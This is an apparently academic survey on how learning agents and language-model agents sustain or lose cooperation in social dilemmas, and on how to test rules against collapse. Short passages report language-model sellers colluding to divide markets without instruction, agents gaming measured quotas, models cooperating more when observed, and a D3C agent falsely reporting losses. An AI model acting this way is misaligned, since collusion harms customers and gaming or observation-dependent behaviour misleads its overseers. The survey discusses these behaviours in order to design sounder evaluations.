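### Learners that value the future

When agents keep their own goals, a learned strategy lasts only if every action it prescribes is worth more to the agent than the alternatives. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this requirement as conditions on γ, the weight a learner gives to the next round's reward relative to this round's.

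In repeated play with one partner, tit-for-tat fails the test. The best reply to it is to cooperate always or defect always, depending on γ, so learners drift away from it. A strategy that passes is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both partners made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. It is stable if

γ > c/(b − c).

When the recipient gains five times what the donor gives up, γ has to exceed only 0.25. In the milder prisoner's dilemma, where the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. For image scoring, the earlier condition q > c/b, where q is a donor's chance of knowing its recipient's record, becomes γq > c/b, which is stricter for learners that discount the future.

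Cooperation can also be stable without names or records if the shared environment responds to what agents do. In another of their models, helping costs an agent c and is worth b_A to the other agent while the environment is healthy, but b_B once it degrades. Any defection degrades the environment, and mutual cooperation restores it. Unconditional cooperation is stable if γ > c/(b_A − b_B). With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, γ must exceed one third.

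This works less well in groups. Suppose that k agents play a public goods game in which the pot multiplies by r_A in a healthy environment and by r_B in a degraded one, and that the chance of degradation equals the share of defectors. A lone defector in a healthy environment saves 1 − r_A/k per unit it withholds. With probability 1/k it degrades the environment, which lowers its next payoff by r_A − r_B. Cooperation is therefore stable in the healthy state only if

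k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

Since γ is below 1 and r_B is above 1, k must be less than 2r_A − 1. If the healthy pot triples, no group larger than four can sustain cooperation this way. The ten players with their public count sustained it easily because a single missing contribution ended cooperation for good, whereas in this model a lone defector in a group of ten suffers no damage nine times out of ten.

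Severe damage can offset some of this. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy for long-term collective action under risk of collapse* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues examined groups whose members can trigger an environmental collapse by defecting. They found that if the collapse is severe and distant enough, caring enough about the future turns the dilemma into a coordination problem or even makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Under other conditions, even caring strongly about the future does not help.

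Geng and colleagues also ran simulations in which Q-learners that initially rated defection above cooperation learned to cooperate. These learners began by choosing all their moves at random and explored less over time, so they had no established habit of defecting. They also weighted rewards in the next round at 99.9% of those in the current one. In another game, where cooperation and defection are both stable, agents left defection sooner when they updated after fewer interactions, because their estimates were noisier. The typical time to leave defection grew exponentially with the number of interactions per update.

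Deliberate exploration may go further and remove the defecting attractor. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study learners that obey an extended form of replicator dynamics. Let z be the logarithm of an agent's odds of choosing one action over another, D the difference in long-run value between the two, and η the strength of exploration. With time suitably scaled, z changes at the rate

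D − ηz.

Without exploration, z keeps growing as long as one action is worth more, so agents become more and more fixed in their choice. Exploration counteracts this. In a prisoner's dilemma with a responsive environment, occasional cooperation helps keep the environment healthy, which raises the value of cooperating. If agents value the future enough and explore at an intermediate level, the population can then converge to cooperation from every starting point.

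The drawback of this remedy is that exploring agents never stop defecting altogether. The equation settles at z = D/η. If cooperation is worth 1 more than defection (D = 1) and η is 0.5, agents still defect about 12% of the time.

### Cooperation that only looks stable

Simulated learners sometimes appear to settle into cooperation when nothing sustains it. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two Q-learners that played a prisoner's dilemma and could not respond to each other's past moves. Under some settings, the pair cooperated for so long that an observer would take it for a stable outcome, but the cooperation was temporary and another agent could have exploited it.

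Models based on replicator dynamics do not show this phase because they update a learner's estimates for all actions at once. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so if it rarely tries defection, its estimate of the payoff from defection can stay wrong for a long time. Goll and colleagues also found that giving more weight to the future can make behaviour oscillate without settling, so the stability conditions above may not hold for these learners.

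In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues found a similar illusion in a one-shot donation game, where helping costs c and gives the other player b. Two learners that start with optimistic estimates can remain mostly cooperative if they explore less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of the time, or about 29% when b is twice c. If they explore more, they discover that defection pays better, and cooperation disappears.

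### A price that works from any start

Most of these results depend on the starting mix or on how the agents learn. William Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002) describes a rule that depends much less on either. In its model, a planner sets road tolls that change with the traffic, and drivers gradually switch to whatever suits them better. Sandholm used the term *evolutionary implementation* for cases where such adjustment leads to the efficient outcome from any starting point.

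Suppose, for example, that a share x of the agents fish the same ground. Each of them earns 1 − x, and those who stay ashore earn nothing. Fishing earns more than staying ashore as long as x is below 1, so learners keep joining until everyone fishes and nobody earns anything. Total earnings are x(1 − x), which is highest when half the agents fish.

Each additional boat lowers the combined earnings of the others by x, the share of agents currently fishing. If every boat has to pay x, it keeps 1 − 2x. Fishing is then profitable while fewer than half the agents fish and loses money when more do, so any mixed population moves towards one half. At that point, dividing the payments equally among all agents gives each of them 0.25.

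The rule works because the charge makes each agent's gain equal to the group's gain, so total earnings rise whenever agents switch to what pays them better. Agents need neither foresight nor knowledge of the rule's purpose, whereas the equilibrium of Varian's compensation mechanism requires them to know the harm. Whoever sets the price has to know how many are fishing and how much harm one more boat does, but not what fishing is worth to each agent. The guarantee holds only if total earnings have a single peak, since learners could otherwise stop at a lower one.

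The price also has to apply to everyone. Suppose that 40% of the agents refuse to pay and fish for free. The others then fish only until the total reaches one half, so just 10% of the population pays to fish. Each refuser earns 0.5, while each participant gets about 0.08 from its share of the proceeds. Even if everyone had agreed to pay at first, a single agent in a large population could double its income from 0.25 to 0.5 by refusing to pay.

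The price-setter must therefore be able to enforce payment or control access to the resource. The provider of a rate-limited service can charge this way because it can turn away agents that do not pay, but nobody can turn agents away from an open fishery.

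## How to measure whether a rule moves a population out of collapse

Whether a rule prevents collapse often depends on which side of a tipping point the population's initial mix of agents falls. Researchers who start every run with the same mix cannot detect this tipping point. They may credit a rule with saving a population that would have recovered without it, or reject a rule that would have worked from a slightly better starting mix.

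### A map of starting points

A more informative test covers many starting states:

1. Define failure and set a time limit.
2. Choose the quantities that describe the population, such as the cooperating share and the stock.
3. Lay out a grid of starting states and run the population several times from each, without the rule.
4. Repeat the runs from the same states with the rule in force, and change nothing else.
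5. Compare the size of the collapsing region, the tipping share and the time to failure.

The definition of failure and the time limit can decide the result. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, the stock survives in the long run only if more than two thirds of the players cooperate. Suppose that failure means a stock below 10% of capacity, and that a constant share of players cooperates from a full pool:

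| Cooperating share | Stock at the start of round 20 | First round below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under 1% | 8 |
| 60% | 5% | 14 |
| 65% | 13% | 26 |
| 70% | 28% | Never |

In a twenty-round trial, the pool with 65% cooperators would count as a success, although its stock is heading for zero. To catch such cases, researchers can run some populations for much longer, or check whether the stock is still falling when the trial ends. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' 24-round energy experiment, agents bought energy from the utility grid when the shared reserve ran short. At the highest scarcity, 93–99% of these purchases came in the second half, so a twelve-round trial would have missed nearly all of them.

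Time limits also distort average survival times. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated fishing communities of language-model agents that ran for at most 50 rounds, because most had collapsed by about that point in preliminary runs. A community still alive at round 50 might have lasted longer, so recording its lifetime as exactly 50 would understate the benefit of a rule that prolongs survival.

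The share of agents that cooperate may not be enough to predict a population's future, since it does not distinguish tit-for-tat players from unconditional cooperators. Language-model agents also respond to what they remember, so their starting state includes a history of earlier rounds.

Step 4 requires control conditions. Rules that work by informing agents need a placebo control. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that language models generally cooperated more when they read that their partner was similar to them, but that it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful comparison or was random. A test of a public tally should therefore compare a true count with both a random count and no count.

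Another useful control is to remove the reason to cooperate. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had groups of six language-model agents contribute towards a target. If a group missed it, a catastrophe could destroy everyone's savings. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and contributing could only cost them money. A group of such agents might therefore reach its target under a new rule without responding to the rule.

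If the simulation program also carries out the rule, it never loses a payment or miscounts a vote. Some runs should therefore include such failures as often as they would occur in real use.

Field data can also suggest where a tipping share lies. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) analyses public goods games in 134 Honduran villages. Villages had about an even chance of ending with high contributions if 60% of players contributed more than 5.75 lempiras early on. But the players chose their own early contributions, so generous villages may have differed in other ways that kept contributions high. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the starting shares at random.

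The same study calls 5.75 lempiras a tipping point for contributions, but contributions tended to move towards that amount from both above and below, as they would with an attractor. Near a tipping point, they would move away from it.

### Basin stability

The *basin of attraction* of a state is the set of starting points from which a system ends up there. The collapsing region is thus the basin of the bad attractors. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) proposes measuring a state's stability by the volume of its basin. It interprets this *basin stability* as the probability that the system returns to the state after a random, possibly large disturbance.

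One of their examples is a simplified rainforest that regrows only while tree cover stays above a critical level, which rises as the climate gets drier. Suppose an undisturbed forest settles at 80% cover. If the critical level rises from 20% to 60%, the basin shrinks from 80% to 40% of all possible levels of cover, but the forest recovers from the loss of a few trees exactly as fast as before. The speed of recovery from small disturbances therefore doesn't show that the basin has shrunk, and a population that easily absorbs one defector may likewise be close to collapse.

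To estimate basin stability, researchers draw starting states at random from a chosen region, run the system from each, and count how many runs reach the desired state. If the true share is S and they draw T starts, the standard error is

√(S(1 − S)/T).

With 500 random starting states, the standard error of an estimated proportion is below 2.3 percentage points, however many quantities describe the system. A full grid quickly becomes impractical because ten levels for each of six quantities make a million starting states.

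The answer depends on the region from which the starts come. Take the payment of 0.5 that halved the tipping share of tit-for-tat in five-round matches, from 25% to 12.5%. The measured benefit of this rule varies as follows:

| Starting shares drawn evenly from | Runs ending in defection without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0–20% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 0–10% | 100% | 100% |
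| 50–100% | 0% | 0% |

An author could make the rule look excellent or useless by choosing the range. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) recommends a distribution that reflects what is known about how likely different disturbances are. Authors should also report the tipping share, which does not depend on this choice.

Schultz and colleagues tested the method on systems whose basins interlock in complicated ways. When the boundary between basins was fractal, rounding errors changed the outcome of individual runs but had no systematic effect on the estimated volumes. The method failed when every part of one basin had pieces of another arbitrarily close by, because the estimates then varied by up to 50% depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the estimate at lower precision and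 seeing whether it changes by more than the sampling error.

*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) measures the smallest disturbance that pushes a system out of its basin, which also identifies the most dangerous direction. This can reveal a weakness that the basin's volume alone can hide, since a rule may enlarge the basin of cooperation overall and still leave the population vulnerable to one kind of exploiter.

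Basin stability also ignores how a system behaves while it returns. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) extends the measure to include this behaviour, for example by accounting for the return time. For a fishery, one could count a run as a recovery only if the stock returns within ten years and never falls low enough to ruin the fishers.

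*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) weights the welfare of each equilibrium by the volume of its basin, and the same method can add welfare to the measurement here. In the five-round matches, each agent earns 10 under full cooperation and 5 under universal defection. If starting points are drawn evenly, the expected payoff per agent is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75 without the payment and about 9.4 with it.

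### Prevention, rescue and withdrawal

A rule may prevent collapse from a healthy start, rescue a population already in decline, or establish cooperation that continues after the rule ends. Each effect needs its own test. The pool in Willis and colleagues' experiment starts full, and the energy reserve starts at its most productive level, so adding a rule at the start of either experiment would test only prevention.

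Testing whether a rule can rescue a population requires introducing it after the decline has begun. The timing matters because some losses are irreversible. If every agent defects in one round, the common pool empties and no later rule can restore it. Agents that remember many defections may also trust a new rule less than newcomers do.

The effect of withdrawing a rule also depends on timing. Suppose 20% of agents play tit-for-tat in the five-round matches when the payment of 0.5 comes into force, and their share starts to grow. If the payment ends when their share has reached 24%, the population slides back into defection, because the tipping share returns to 25% without the payment. If the payment ends at 26%, cooperation keeps spreading. A temporary rule can therefore have a permanent effect, but only if cooperation is also an attractor without the rule.

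Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested whether "anchoring agents", programs that always contributed everything they had to a public good, had a lasting effect. Groups of ten played ten rounds with zero, one or two anchors. Without anchors, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one anchor they stayed roughly level, and with two they rose.

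The language-model agents then played a single round with nine supposed strangers and no anchors, and most reverted to self-interest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with the earlier situation without adopting a cooperative norm. That may be right, but besides the anchors, the agents lost their partners, their record of contributions and any prospect of another round, any of which could make cooperation less attractive. A direct test of withdrawal would remove the anchors and let the remaining agents continue their game.

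### From 512 strategies to 512 users

The experiments by Willis and colleagues come closest to such a map for large groups of language-model agents. For each of three games, three models wrote 512 strategies when given a "Collective" instruction, such as to be altruistic, and 512 when given a "Selfish" one. They then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from each model's strategies and varied the share of Collective strategies from zero to one, with 200 random draws for each mix.

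In the public goods game, welfare in groups built on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini dropped sharply when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Groups built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well even when all their strategies were Selfish. Gemini groups did much worse in the common-pool game, where groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare score even when all their strategies were Collective.

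The Collective share in these maps is based on instructions, which only roughly predict behaviour. Across all possible histories of a small public goods game, Claude's Collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and Gemini's only 39%. The strategies were also fixed, so the maps show how a mix performs over twenty rounds but not how the mix would change.

In a second experiment, 512 users adopted and dropped models and instructions. In each generation they played four games in random groups. Each user then compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more. Occasional random changes kept every option in play. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, welfare efficiency was as follows:

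| Game | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Everyone always defects | Everyone always cooperates | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | Contributors are always one short of the threshold | Contributors always just meet the threshold | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | Everyone defects in the first round | Everyone cooperates until the last round, then defects | 91% | 15% |

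The reference points affect how to read these scores. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 in each round if at least half the group contributes, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1. The worst outcome is falling one contributor short, because many players then give up their unit for nothing. In a group of 64, universal defection scores 24% on this scale, so the reported 23% is slightly worse than if nobody had ever contributed.

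The share of users with Collective strategies can also be a misleading measure. When Willis and colleagues made users much more likely to copy higher earners, that share fell in small common-pool groups from 61% under weak selection to 12%. But welfare rose from 83% to 94%, because most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which managed the pool well in groups of four.

The imitation runs did not start from a grid of different shares, so they show where populations tend to settle but not how wide a range of starting shares leads to collapse. They also don't show what the public tally contributes, because no condition withheld it. Isolating its effect would require the models to write new strategies for a game without a tally, since the existing strategies use it to choose their moves. Hu and colleagues compared a group average with a list of individual contributions, but also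 had no condition without feedback.

Group size and population size are separate quantities. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and changed the group size. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six members and changed the population size, using the measured payoffs of their models to calculate which would spread by imitation. In a population of six agents, the model that contributed least had the advantage. In a population of thirty with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high.

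For example, six players each start with 40 units, and their group needs 120 to meet its target. Five players contribute 20 each, but the sixth skips its last payment and gives only 18. The group misses the target, so everyone loses their remaining units with probability 0.9. On average, the five keep 2 units each and the sixth keeps 2.2, whereas each would have kept 20 if the sixth had also given 20. An agent that compares only these six players would copy the sixth. In a larger population, agents can also copy members of groups that met their target.

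### Which path counts as overuse

In their energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure overuse against the level at which the reserve regrows fastest, which is half full. Their *reserve gap* is the average percentage by which the reserve falls short of that level, counting rounds at or above it as zero. The gap was zero for all three models when demand was below peak regrowth. It was 13–36% when demand exceeded peak regrowth by a tenth and 39–58% when the excess was a fifth.

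A reserve below half full is less productive, but agents that care little about the future might still prefer to use it up. The team therefore calculated two other paths, giving service less weight in each successive round. On the first, a planner chooses a policy for all four agents to maximise their combined service. On the second, called open access, each agent considers only its own service.

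If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, both calculations preserve the reserve in every condition. If it counts only 90% as much, open access leads to gaps of 36% and 58% in the two scarcity conditions, close to the language models' results. At that weight, the planner still preserves the reserve under the highest scarcity. The depletion was therefore avoidable, but whether it was a mistake for each agent depends on how much that agent valued future rounds. The experiment cannot show whether it was a mistake, because agents that planned badly or misunderstood regrowth could have depleted the reserve in the same way. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, since clearer information about regrowth would help confused agents but not impatient ones.

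Another weakness of the reserve gap is that heavy use lowers the benchmark by wearing out the reserve and reducing its capacity. A reserve of 24 kilowatt-hours is 20% short if capacity is 60, but only about 9% short if wear has reduced capacity to 53. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore report lost capacity alongside the gap.

### Exploiters and gamed measures

A population that cooperates with copies of itself may fail as soon as a different agent joins. In Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups, agents that contributed exactly their fair share often missed the group's target when one other agent stopped contributing in the last round. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach it. A test of a rule should therefore add exploiters to a cooperating population, starting with one and then adding more, and record whether they earn more than the others and whether imitators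 copy them.

The exploiters should also be able to make the illegal moves that Hurwicz described. If the rule relies on reputation, some should be able to change names. If it relies on a contract, some should be able to comply with it while doing harm it does not cover. An agent that always defects openly is a weak test of a rule designed to detect open defection.

Agents may also improve the measured quantity without improving the outcome, as when they keep to a quota of requests but make each one larger. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the load on the service directly and by including at least one measure that the rule doesn't use and the agents can't see. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly scored each run afterwards against benchmarks that the agents never saw.

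Being observed can change how agents behave. Hu and colleagues asked agents to predict what others would contribute, and compared the predictions with what the agents gave. GPT-4.1 gave more than it predicted others would give only when individual contributions were public and the group included two anchors. A researcher who measured cooperation only under those conditions would overestimate how much the model cooperates in private.

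### How many runs

Agents in the same run influence one another, so a run with a hundred agents is still a single observation of whether a population collapses. This makes small studies easy to overinterpret. Suppose that a rule fails to save the population in all five runs of a trial. If its true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.52. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore includes success rates up to about 52%:

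| Runs, all without success | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 4% |

A rule that succeeds in all five runs could likewise still fail about half the time. Hu and colleagues ran each condition three times and set the models to answer the same prompt as consistently as possible. Their three runs may therefore be less informative than three independent ones, although the full design of 108 games gives more evidence about effects that appear across many conditions.

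Smaller differences between conditions take more runs to detect. If three of five populations survive with a rule and none of five survive without it, chance alone would put all three survivors in the group with the rule about 8% of the time. To reliably detect an increase in survival from 50% to 80%, researchers need about 40 runs with the rule and 40 without it.

Fewer runs are enough when the effect is clear. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had only ten runs per condition, but for each model, the reserve gap was larger in every run with demand a tenth above peak regrowth than in any run with demand equal to peak regrowth. If the conditions made no difference, a model's runs would separate this way by chance once in 184,756 cases.

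Researchers can save runs by first testing a coarse grid of starting conditions, then adding more near the boundary between collapse and survival, where outcomes are least certain. Small collapsing regions take many runs to measure precisely. If 2% of starting conditions lead to collapse, a sample of 500 contains about ten of them, and the estimate has a relative standard error of about 30%. If collapse would be catastrophic, even a region this small can matter more than all the rest.

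### Whose welfare counts

If a score covers only the participants, they can score well by harming others. According to studies cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, language-model agents in simulated markets can collude or divide the market without being told to. These sellers have solved a social dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the rest. Threats that protect a fishery can also sustain a cartel, as Green and Porter's price wars showed.

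Suppose customers buy 12 − p units at price p, and each unit costs the sellers 2 to make. When competition holds the price at 4, the sellers earn 16 and the customers gain 32. If the sellers agree on a price of 7, they earn 25, the highest joint profit possible, and the customers gain only 12.5. If we measured welfare by the sellers' earnings alone, we would count the agreement as a success, even though the combined gain of sellers and customers fell from 48 to 37.5.

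Tewolde argues that evaluators should check who benefits and who loses instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer. He also proposes "mechanism cards", which would document what a cooperation mechanism requires, what it guarantees, and how it performed and failed in tests.

A rule may cause harm outside the experiment. In the energy commons, agents could protect their shared reserve by buying more energy from the utility grid. The reserve gap would shrink, but the extra demand could raise prices or cause shortages for the grid's other customers, whom the simulation does not include.

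## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with random moves, plays the same game many times, and gradually favours the moves that earn more reward. Nobody writes its strategy, so researchers can use groups of such agents to test whether self-interested learners find the cooperative equilibria that theory describes. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used small neural networks or tables of estimated rewards. More recently, agents have learned how to judge each other's reputations, and researchers have applied reputation to devices that train an AI model together.

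### Why separate learners defect

Most of these experiments use *independent learners*, agents that learn only from their own rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. In the ten-player public goods game, such an agent learns that it earns more by keeping its unit, and its reward does not include the losses to the other nine. All ten agents learn to keep their units, and contributions disappear.

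The threats that sustain cooperation in theory are hard to learn by trial and error. The algorithm credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same *episode* (one full run of the game), but other agents usually change their habits over many episodes. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agent that rewards others for cooperating may get no sign within the episode that the reward worked. An agent that punishes defectors faces the same delay.

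Some independent learners cooperate despite the incentive to defect. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien had pairs of learners play a prisoner's dilemma 4,000 times, and only some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection.

### Apples that stop growing back

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied groups of agents, twelve in several experiments, that collected apples on a grid. The chance that a picked apple grows back in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 10% for more than four, 5% for three or four, 1% for one or two, and zero for none. A patch that agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Agents can also "tag" each other with a beam, which removes the tagged agent from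 the game for 25 steps but does not directly change either agent's reward.

An agent that played alone learned to harvest sustainably, since it bore the whole loss from overharvesting. For groups, the team tracked four measures:

| Measure | Definition | Values for twelve agents |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward per step | Higher if agents collect more apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards | 1 if all collect the same, about 0.08 if one collects everything |
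| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 if the harvest is steady, about 250 if a steady harvest ends halfway |
| Peace | Average number of agents not in time-out | 12 if nobody tags |

The groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For about 900 episodes, the agents picked whatever apples they came across. The stock stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to its eventual peak. Then the agents became so good at finding apples that, at the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability began to recover, and both eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

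The recovery came from agents tagging each other with a beam that put the target in time-out. They learned to do this when apples were scarce, so that they could take the apples themselves, and later did it even when apples were more plentiful. If each of twelve agents spends a quarter of its time in time-out, only nine are harvesting on average, which gives the stock more time to regrow. When the team disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

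In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of a small territory, kept a healthy stock there and collected more than they did, while the other eleven depleted most of the map. When all agents could tag, tagging's effect on equality depended on the map's walls. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. If one region was also more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

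Agents also fought more than was best for the group. Late in training, tagging earned an agent more reward than not tagging, whatever the others did, but the average reward would have been highest if seven agents had not tagged.

The simulation made recovery easier than in a real commons. It restored the apples after every episode, so the agents could learn from hundreds of failed harvests, whereas a real fishery may never recover from its first collapse. It also gave every agent a weapon that could remove other agents without their consent. The agents chose whom to exclude without a central authority, but they relied on the program to carry out every exclusion.

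### Fishing by the calendar

Agents can also reduce pressure on a stock by taking turns, if they have a way to decide whose turn it is. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery with up to 64 agents. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing and knew only its own last effort and catch. In one version, all agents also saw a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week. For comparison, the same kind of agents learned without it.

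With the number, the stock lasted the full 500 steps over a 46% wider range of scarcity on average. The total catch rose by 258% on average, but the gain in one setting was 3,306%, so a few cases in which the comparison group caught very little may account for much of the average. When fish were abundant, the gain fell below 10%.

In one group of four, agents 1 and 3 learned to fish on the first and third numbers, and agents 2 and 4 on the second and fourth. Without the number, all four fished at every step with about 40% of their maximum effort. In a group of two with a cycle of three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

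The method worked less well in large groups. A very small stock in this model multiplies by about 2.72 in each step. If N agents all fish at full effort, they catch a share N/2K of it, where K is the level at which an unfished stock settles. The stock survives if

2.72 × (1 − N/2K) > 1,

that is, if K exceeds about 0.79N. With the number, eight agents could sustain a fishery only 40% as large as this, but 64 agents failed even at 80%. With a different learning algorithm, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable strategies at all, with or without the number.

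A public tally lets agents respond when somebody takes too much, but it needs an honest count. The number in the fishery is an arbitrary signal that carries no information about the fish or the agents. Any clock can supply it, so it needs no executing device, but agents cannot use it to detect or deter a cheat. An agent that fished on every number would immediately catch more, while everyone would share the damage to the stock. Such a signal is therefore most useful when agents mainly need to avoid acting at the same time, as the eleven coding agents that shared one access key did.

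### Fines that go to the punisher

Schmid and colleagues let groups of 32, 64 and 128 learners fine each other in a public goods game where the pot doubled. In each round, the program paired the agents at random, and each agent named an action for which it would fine its partner. If the partner had taken that action, the program transferred the fine from the partner to the punisher. More than 90% of agents ended up cooperating, whereas cooperation was low and unstable in the same game without fines. In both versions, the agents saw how many had cooperated in the previous round.

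The punished agent could not refuse the fine, so the program enforced the punishment. The fines were also very large. In the experiments with groups of 64, they ranged from 50 to 160, while an agent gained about 0.97 by withholding its unit. Larger fines produced more cooperation.

The punisher keeps the fine, so punishing defectors costs it nothing, which addresses second-order free riding. But an agent can also profit by fining cooperators. With 64 agents and fines of 160, an average of about 50 agents ended up cooperating and fining defectors, 10 cooperating and fining cooperators, and 4 defecting and fining cooperators. In this population, an agent that fines defectors collects about 10 per round (160 × 4/63), while one that fines cooperators collects about 150.

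Each of the 50 could therefore have earned far more by fining cooperators instead. If most of them had switched, cooperating would have earned less than defecting, and cooperation would probably have collapsed. They may have kept their strategy only because the experiment reduced their exploration almost to zero. Schmid and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar puzzle in their two-player games. So the high level of cooperation is weak evidence that the rule would work with agents that keep looking for better strategies.

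### Paying someone to clean the river

In *Cleanup*, a game that several teams have used to test side payments, agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish learners leave it to others and soon have no apples.

Christoffersen and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees efficient contracts under ideal conditions, tested whether learners could find such contracts in Cleanup, the harvest game and several other settings. For example, one agent could offer to pay another for every polluted square it cleaned. The team trained groups of two, four and eight agents and compared them with selfish agents without contracts, agents that could voluntarily reward each other, and a central controller that chose every agent's moves.

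According to the paper, a training method designed for contracts did about as well as the controller, or better, in Cleanup and the harvest game. The controller also had to learn and had only a fixed amount of training, so this result does not mean that the agents found the best possible outcome. The program was an executing device, since a contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. It carried out contracts by changing the agents' rewards directly, so no agent could break one.

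In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a principal designs the contract. It recruits up to five cleaners to work alongside five harvesters and pays them from a tax on the harvest. The cleaners share the tax equally, however much each one cleans, so they face a social dilemma of their own. Training was slower and less stable with five cleaners than with one, and a high tax also made training more volatile. If the harvesters cannot refuse the tax, the principal is acting as an enforcer.

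A voluntary gift needs no contract, but a selfish agent has no reason to give one once another agent has cleaned the river. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that the option to give gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. It may still affect learning. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Lupu and Precup (2020) let agents in a version of the harvest game send each other rewards of 1. Under one of the three gift budgets they tried, the giver lost exactly what the recipient gained, which makes the gift a true side payment.

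Yang and colleagues tackled the delay between a gift and its effect. Each of their agents learns an *incentive function*, which determines how much it rewards others for their actions:

1. The agents play an episode and reward each other.
2. Each recipient adjusts its behaviour to its total reward, including the gifts.
3. The agents play again, and each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase what it earns from the game, minus a charge for the rewards it gave.

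In the third step, the giver uses the chain rule to multiply the effect of its gift on the recipient's behaviour by the effect of that behaviour on its own earnings. It can therefore take into account what the recipient learns from a gift when valuing it.

The team tested the method in a game where one agent can pull a lever, for a reward of −1, so that the other can leave through a door for a reward of 10. Ordinary independent learners never achieved a positive reward, but agents with incentive functions consistently found the best outcome. They also came close to the best division of labour in Cleanup, although Gemp and colleagues note that this was a very restricted version of the game.

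The method requires a giver to know or model how the others learn. The gifts also create new reward, because the program does not deduct them from the reward that shapes the rest of the giver's behaviour. The charge in the third step affects only how the giver adjusts its incentives. Gemp and colleagues object that nobody explains where the extra reward comes from.

D3C lets each agent divide its reward between itself and the others, with shares that always add up to one. An agent starts by keeping 99%. It occasionally tries a slightly different division for a random length of time, and if its results get worse, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Nobody sets the shares centrally, but the program broadcasts every agent's reward to the others and has each agent learn from the resulting mixture.

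In five-player Cleanup, agents using D3C earned more reward than selfish agents, individually and in total, over ten training runs. Among agents trained to maximise the group's total reward, three always ate apples while two cleaned and got nothing. With D3C, the agents took turns and all of them earned something. In another game, two agents came close to the highest joint reward, though they sometimes stopped cooperating and then resumed.

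D3C depends on truthful reports. An agent could falsely report a large loss whenever the others eat apples and assign most of it to them. Their algorithms would treat the loss as their own, and they would learn to leave the apples to the liar. A system that transferred real money could avoid this particular trick, because the liar would have to pay for the losses it invented.

### Reputation with a built-in bonus

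*Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Vinh and colleagues, 2026) applies reputation to *federated learning*, in which devices train a shared AI model without handing over their data. In the decentralised version, devices exchange updates with their neighbours because no server combines them. A free-rider uses its neighbours' updates without sharing its own.

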